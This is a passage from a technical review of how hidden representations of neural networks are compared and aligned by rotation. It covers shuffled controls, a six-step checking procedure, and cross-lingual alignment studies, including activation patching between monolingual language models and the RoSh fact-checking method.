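A useless rotation should give an R² of −1. Its predictions vary as much as the targets but are unrelated to them, so the squared error is twice the variance of the targets and R² = 1 − 2 = −1. A regression that learns nothing can shrink its predictions towards the average, which should bring R² close to 0, so the positive values for ridge regression and CCA are odd. Lu and colleagues attribute them to marginal statistics, which are properties of each set of vectors that survive the shuffle. Computing R² relative to zero instead of the average would produce positive values on uncentred data, and so would having related items on both sides of the split.

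The shuffled rotation scores near zero in the study's main text but near −1 in its appendix. Both values are far below 0.9, so the conclusion about shared geometry stands. Each map also needs its own shuffled control, because an R² of 0.2 would be strong evidence of shared geometry for a whitened rotation but no evidence for the ridge regression.

### A good fit and a working part

Lu and colleagues also tested whether aligned vectors from one model could change the shape another model predicts. They took the vectors for a hairpin, a stretch of protein folded back on itself, and inserted them into ESMFold's calculation for a protein that has a helix at that place. ESMFold's own vectors changed the predicted shape to a hairpin in at most 22% of cases, depending on the block. Rotated vectors from OpenFold did so in about 15% of cases and those from Boltz-1 in about 10%, in the same late blocks.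 The test included only the roughly 40% of pairs for which replacing everything at every block had worked.

In a few of the earliest blocks, the fit between models had a small positive R², but inserting vectors there produced no hairpins. Lu and colleagues suspect that those fits reflect how the models encode position in the sequence.

Models can make very different predictions even when their hidden layers match much more closely. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, damaged language models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families and then retrained them to restore their hidden layers. Each layer reached a CKA of about 0.99 with the original, but the repaired models' perplexity was 100 to 10,000 times worse than the originals', and their most likely next tokens almost never agreed with the originals'. Training on the originals' output probabilities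 instead brought perplexity to within about 1% and agreement to 98%, although the hidden layers were no better aligned.

Han's explanation is that rotating a layer's activations leaves CKA unchanged but changes the next layer's input. If a layer is restored only up to a rotation, the following weights receive activations in the wrong coordinates unless those weights are rotated too. CKA's low sensitivity to weak directions could add to the damage, since a score of 0.99 is possible even with large errors in them.

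### A procedure

Researchers comparing two models by rotation can guard against these errors in six steps, each of which rules out a different explanation for a high score.

1. **Centre.** Subtract each model's mean, computed on the fitting items. This rules out agreement that comes only from the average vector.
2. **Split.** Fit the map on some items and score it on others. Keep near-duplicates and items from the same document, protein or person on one side of the split. This rules out a map that has merely memorised its pairs.
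3. **Shuffle.** Repeat the whole analysis at least 200 times with scrambled pairs, including the centring and the split. This rules out scores that the method produces without any correspondence. A shuffle cannot rule out similarity that both networks inherit from the inputs or from their design, because that similarity depends on the true pairing. Untrained networks of the same design provide a control for it.
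4. **Compare map classes.** Score a permutation, a rotation and a general linear map on the same held-out items, each against its own shuffled control. If the rotation does as well as the linear map, the freedom to stretch and shear does not explain the fit. If only the linear map works, one model's coordinates predict the other's, but the distances differ.
5. **Correct for the layer search.** Compare the best score over all layer pairs with the best score in each shuffle. Alternatively, choose the layers on one set of items and report the score on another. This rules out a match that stands out only because there were hundreds of candidates.
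6. **Test the function.** Put the mapped activations into the receiving model and measure what it does, with shuffled-pair maps as a control. This rules out a fit that reproduces the strong directions and loses the ones that the later layers use. The sender should also face inputs on which a shortcut and the intended feature disagree, since stitched networks can succeed through the wrong information.

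## Aligning language models trained in different languages, 2019–2026

A static word embedding gives a word the same vector in every sentence, but a language model computes a new vector each time the word occurs. A dictionary entry such as "bear" and *oso* therefore no longer pairs one vector with one vector. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment of Contextual Word Embeddings, with Applications to Zero-shot Dependency Parsing*, Schuster, Ram and colleagues (2019) solved this problem for ELMo, an early model of this kind, by averaging each word's vectors over many sentences. They fitted a Procrustes rotation to the averages of known translations, then applied that rotation to every individual vector.

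The mean represents a word well only if the word's vectors lie close together. In ELMo, the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between a vector and its word's mean was 0.18, compared with 0.85 between the means of different words. The average distance to the mean was only slightly larger, 0.21, for words with several unrelated meanings. The vectors of "bear" formed separate clouds for the animal and the verb. After the rotation, these clouds lay near the Spanish words *oso* (the animal) and *tener* (to have), because a rotation preserves each vector's offset from the mean.

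Schuster and colleagues then trained a parser, which finds the grammatical structure of sentences, and ran it on languages it had not seen in training. Across six languages, the share of words it attached to the right word with the right relation was on average 6.8 percentage points higher than the best earlier system's. That system used one fixed vector per word, so the gain reflects both richer vectors and the alignment.

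Multilingual models seemed to make alignment unnecessary, since one network trained on many languages learns to place translations near each other. To find out why this happens, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, trained BERT-style models on English together with French, Russian or Chinese, and removed the shared parts one at a time. They then trained each model on English examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it in the other language. Removing all shared vocabulary lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on average, while giving each language its own weights in the lowest six of the eight layers lowered it by 22.6 points.

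Wu and colleagues also trained BERT models on one language each, with no shared weights, and found that a linear map could align their hidden layers afterwards. They suggested that different languages produce similarly shaped representations, which a joint model can overlay to save capacity.

### Separate models for nine languages

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, tested this idea on models that predict the next token, as current language models do. They used nine models from Goldfish, a family of small models each trained on a single language. The languages were English, French, German, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. The models have the same design, with 125 million parameters, 12 layers and 768 dimensions, but different vocabularies, weights and training texts. English text hidden in the other eight corpora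 could have linked the models, so Zhou and colleagues ran a language classifier on 5,000 lines from each corpus. It confidently labelled at most 0.1% of the lines in those eight corpora as English.

The paired items are sentences and their translations. Zhou and colleagues represented each sentence by a weighted average of its token vectors, with more weight on later tokens, whose vectors reflect more of the sentence. On one collection of translated sentences, linear CKA between the last layers averaged 0.78 over the 36 language pairs, and 0.17 when they shuffled the sentences of one language. The pair-by-pair values in their appendix average somewhat higher, about 0.80 and 0.24. Rescaling the scores so that the shuffled value becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1 gives about 0.74 for both sets of values.

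The shuffled control does not isolate meaning, because a sentence and its translation also tend to match in length, names, numbers and punctuation. Comparing individual aligned words, which removes some of these cues, gave a much lower score of 0.38, and shuffling reduced it to 0.03.

CKA was lower for languages whose grammars differed more (a rank correlation of −0.64) and for models that predicted the test sentences less well (−0.43). For word vectors, Vulić and colleagues had attributed most of the variation between language pairs to the training text. In this study, the corpora hold comparable amounts of information, and grammatical distance was still the strongest predictor. The evidence is weaker than 36 independent pairs would provide, since each language appears in eight of them. Grammatical distance also correlates with family and geographic distance, and Zhou and colleagues did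 not try to separate these.

Alignment rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 10, 100 and 1,000 megabytes. The models trained on the two smaller amounts had 39 million parameters, so the step from 10 to 100 megabytes changed the model as well as the data. To test whether the match depended on Goldfish's shared design, Zhou and colleagues also compared five models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from different research groups, one each for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. CKA averaged 0.71, compared with 0.18 after shuffling.

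### Which map connects them

CKA does not produce a map between two models, so Zhou and colleagues fitted three kinds of map in both directions for every language pair. They fitted the maps on 80% of about 5,000 sentence pairs per language pair and tested them on the rest. The affine map is an unconstrained linear map plus a shift, and the neural network has one hidden layer. The table gives averages for the last layer. In the column "all candidates", the search for the translation also includes the sentences used for fitting.

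| Map | P@1, test candidates | P@1, all candidates | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.000 | 2.258 |
| Procrustes | 0.887 | 0.775 | 0.689 |
| Affine | 0.814 | 0.663 | 0.439 |
| Neural network | 0.809 | 0.643 | 0.456 |

Of the three maps, the rotation had the highest P@1 but also the largest error. In word translation, too, less constrained maps fitted better but translated worse. Zhou and colleagues give the same explanation, that a rotation preserves the angles the search depends on. When all candidates were included, the rotation beat the affine map on all 36 pairs.

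It did better still in the middle of the network, at layers 6 to 8, where P@1 among all candidates reached 0.98 from English to French, 0.99 to Russian, 0.98 to Chinese and 0.92 to Arabic. The models' shared design may have contributed to this. When Zhou and colleagues compared Goldfish English with Pythia-160M, an English model from another developer, CKA was highest at the first and last layers and dipped in between.

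Retrieval was again high even though the fit was loose. At layer 8, the residual norm was 0.79 to 0.93 times the norm of the target activations for these four pairs. If the two models' vectors are about equally long, that corresponds to average cosines of roughly 0.57 to 0.69 between the mapped and target activations. The target activations were concentrated in a few dozen directions, and about nine tenths of the squared residual lay outside the ten strongest.

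Zhou and colleagues conclude that the two spaces match along their main directions and differ slightly along many weak ones, so an affine map has no concentrated difference to correct. But the affine map lowered the error by more than a third. Least squares can achieve this by shrinking its predictions, without making the right sentence easier to find.

### Patching a rotated state into another model

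Retrieval tests only whether a researcher can match the two sets of vectors. To test whether a model can use the rotated vectors, Zhou and colleagues applied *activation patching*, which replaces a hidden state as a model runs and measures the effect on its output. They changed the state of one word, whereas model stitching passes every activation through the map.

Suppose the English model reads "The capital of Japan is" and the German model reads "Die Hauptstadt von Frankreich ist" (the capital of France is). The experiment then runs as follows:

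1. Record the English model's hidden state at "Japan" in every layer.
2. Rotate each state with the Procrustes map for that layer.
3. Run the German model, but from layer j to the last layer replace its state at "Frankreich" with the rotated state for "Japan".
4. Compare the probability of "Tokio" as the next word with its probability in an ordinary run.

Japan is the *donor* in this example, and the patch counts as a success if the donor's capital becomes more probable. Thirty countries give 870 combinations of a donor and a different target country. Zhou and colleagues fitted the rotations on averaged sentence vectors and did not refit them, so the test uses a new task and a new position in the sentence.

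They compared four sources for the inserted state:

- *The German model's own state* for "Japan", which needs no map. This measures how well the patch works without any translation between models.
- *The rotated English state.*
- *The English state without rotation*, which tests whether the map is needed.
- *A random state* drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the English model's activations. This tests whether any disturbance of about the right size and shape would do. Zhou and colleagues call it "shuffled", but it involves no shuffled pairs.

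Rotated states transferred from English into French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese succeeded in 66% to 85% of cases, compared with 76% to 98% for the receiving model's own states. Random states succeeded in close to 50% of cases, and unrotated states in fewer. German had the highest success rates, 85% for the rotated states and 98% for the model's own.

#### What counts as success

The paper's abstract claims that the patch "flips the prediction" to the English model's answer in most cases, but the measure does not establish this. If the German model gives "Paris" a probability of 60% and "Tokio" 0.1% before the patch, and 59% and 0.2% after it, the measure counts this as a success, although the model would still answer "Paris".

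More seriously, the donor's capital could become more probable for a reason unrelated to the donor. If the inserted state encoded only "some country", the model might become less sure of Paris and raise the probability of every other capital, including Tokyo. A random state cannot test for this because it probably encodes no country at all. A better control would insert the rotated state for a third country, such as Brazil, and check whether the probability of "Tokio" rises just as often.

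The paper's results with the affine map justify the concern. Zhou and colleagues left that map out of the main comparison because it raised the probability of both capitals, often raising the target's more than the donor's. They found this with a stricter measure, which requires the donor's capital to gain more than the target's, but they report that measure only for the affine map. Applying it to the rotation would settle much of the question.

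The choice of starting layer, j, also favours the method. Zhou and colleagues tried values from 1 to 8 and, for each language, chose one that showed the contrast with the controls well. In separate English–German tests, which covered seven kinds of fact with the same rotations, they fixed j at 2, and the rotated state's success rate for capitals was 79.7% instead of 85%.

| Fact asked for | Cases | German model's own state | Rotated English state | Random state |
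|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 870 | 97.6 | 79.7 | 48.5 |
| Country of a city | 870 | 96.2 | 74.7 | 43.3 |
| City of a landmark | 450 | 76.7 | 60.7 | 38.9 |
| Continent of a country | 398 | 87.9 | 53.3 | 5.3 |
| Author of a work | 132 | 54.5 | 47.0 | 17.4 |
| Composer of a work | 56 | 75.0 | 78.6 | 64.3 |
| Inventor of an invention | 56 | 55.4 | 69.6 | 39.3 |

The rotated state scored higher than the random state on every kind of fact, though the 95% intervals overlap for composers. The random state's rate ranges from 5% to 64%, so each figure should be compared with its own control rather than with 50%. In the last two rows, the rotated state does not beat the German model's own state by a reliable margin, and the intervals are wide because there are only 56 cases.

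Zhou and colleagues list several limits of their study. They stopped at about a billion parameters because larger models described as monolingual have usually been trained on some text in other languages. They tested the rotation and the patching only on languages with plentiful text, and the rotations require translated sentences, which are scarce for many languages. They scored only the first piece of each answer, so the experiment did not test longer text. They also mention a preliminary attempt to stitch two Goldfish models into a bilingual system, but give no figures for it.

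### Rotating one model's activations towards English

A multilingual model can hold a fact in one language and fail to use it in another. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) tried to repair this with a rotation inside a single model. They gave eight openly available models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, 1,500 statements in English and seven other languages and asked whether each was true. They evaluated the answers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The average was 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other languages. The smallest model's AUROC in Arabic was 0.523, close to guessing.

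A linear probe trained on the hidden layers did better than the models' own answers, reaching 0.935 in English and 0.910 elsewhere. The models therefore encoded more about the truth of the statements than they expressed, especially outside English. Ahmad and colleagues' method, RoSh, changes the activation h at the position where the model is about to answer:

h ← (h − m)Q + m_en

Here m and m_en are the average activations for the other language and for English, and Q is the Procrustes rotation between the two languages, fitted on 750 statements in both. The method does this at up to three layers without changing the model's weights. On the other 750 statements, it raised the average for languages other than English from 0.823 to 0.859, closing about three quarters of the gap. Arabic on the smallest model rose to 0.841.

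The map is invertible, so it cannot add or remove information about a statement. Any improvement must come from giving the later layers the same information in coordinates they can use better. Ahmad and colleagues also ran many controls. The averages below come from those runs and differ slightly from the main results.

| Change to the activations | AUROC outside English | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
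| None | 0.820 | – |
| Shift and rotation | 0.853 | – |
| Rotation only | 0.844 | Whether the shift adds anything |
| Shift only | 0.834 | Whether matching the averages is enough |
| Random shift of the same length | 0.819 | Whether any shift would help |
| Right map at the wrong layer | 0.793 | Whether the layer matters |
| Free linear map | 0.786 | Whether the map must be a rotation |
| Random rotation | 0.658 | Whether any rotation would help |
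| Rotation fitted to scrambled pairs | 0.621 | Whether the pairing matters |

The largest differences in the table are the least informative. A random or scrambled rotation puts the activations into coordinates that the later layers cannot use, so it does far worse than leaving them alone. The untouched model and the simple shift are harder baselines, which RoSh beats by 0.033 and 0.019 respectively. The free map was at a disadvantage because it was fitted on only 750 pairs in at least 3,072 dimensions, had a fixed penalty on large weights, and ran at layers chosen for the rotation.

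With fewer pairs than dimensions, the rotation is not unique either. Ahmad and colleagues checked whether this matters in two of the models. At least 98.3% of the squared length of a new activation lay in directions that the fitted statements covered, and switching to the equally good rotation closest to the identity changed the AUROC by less than 0.001. This coverage was easy to achieve because the new statements resemble the fitted ones. The paper describes its statements as a mix of fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts, but according to its appendix, all 1,500 come from 18 sentence templates. Three of these templates, about twin cities, shared borders and official languages, supply 1,098 statements. The result therefore applies to simple facts, and fact-checking of news remains untested.

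Some evidence comes from outside these templates. On KLAR, another test of factual knowledge in several languages, RoSh raised the accuracy of three 8-billion-parameter models in languages other than English by an average of 5.6 points. The method needs the same statements in both languages. Choosing the layers also requires statements labeled true or false, although fitting the rotation does not. Ahmad and colleagues used a single prompt format.

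### Differences left by a second language

RoSh treats differences between languages as errors to remove. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, study such differences for their own sake, much as historical linguists do with vectors from different decades. They ask whether learning a second language changes how a model represents English. They trained 40 models of 310 million parameters each, with the same design, tokenizer and training recipe. Some learned only English, and others learned English and one of eight other languages, such as Chinese, Persian or German.

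They fitted a Procrustes rotation between an English-only model and a bilingual one on 3,000 common English words, and then compared 1,000 other English concepts along 50 contrasts, such as white and red. A *wedding dress* might lie closer to "red" in one model than in the other. If x is a concept's vector and u is the vector of length 1 that points from "white" to "red", the concept's position on the contrast is x · u. The disagreement between two models is the average of

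|x · u − x′ · u′|

over the concepts, where the primes mark the bilingual model.

Two English-only models with different random seeds also disagree, so Mukherjee and colleagues subtract the average disagreement between such models and attribute the rest to the second language. They also compare bilingual and English-only models under two controls. In one, both models see the same amount of English, so the bilingual model trains for twice as long. In the other, both models get the same total amount of training, so the bilingual model sees half as much English. They run each comparison with the same English documents for both models and again with separate ones.

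| What the two models share | English documents | Disagreement between seeds | Median excess for bilingual models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | Same | 2.26 | 0.16 |
| Amount of English | Separate | 2.26 | 0.18 |
| Total training | Same | 3.20 | 0.53 |
| Total training | Separate | 3.20 | 0.32 |

These values are for contextual states, the vectors inside the transformer layers. The excess was positive in all 32 comparisons and, on average, largest in the middle layers. But it was only 7% to 17% as large as the disagreement between two English-only models trained with different random seeds. In the first two rows, it is about the size of the standard deviation among the seed comparisons, which was 0.18. The reference comes from only three pairs of English-only models, and each bilingual condition has one seed. No row holds both the amount of English and the length of training fixed,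 so longer training could explain part of the excess in the first two rows, and less English could explain part of it in the last two.

The main result does not depend on the alignment, because a rotation leaves the inner product x · u unchanged. The average excess was therefore 0.386 whether Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the rotation to the input vectors or to the contextual states. They present that agreement as a check on the method, but any rotation, or no rotation, would have given the same number. Neither the choice of the 3,000 alignment words nor a poor fit could have affected it. With a free affine map, which does change inner products, the excess was 0.580.

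Results for the paper's control words do not support the cultural influence that its examples suggest. The excess in contextual states was 0.483 for the 100 control words, which name ordinary physical things such as parts of the body, and 0.386 for the concepts. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore describe a general change in how the models represent English. They did not test whether this change affects the text the models produce.
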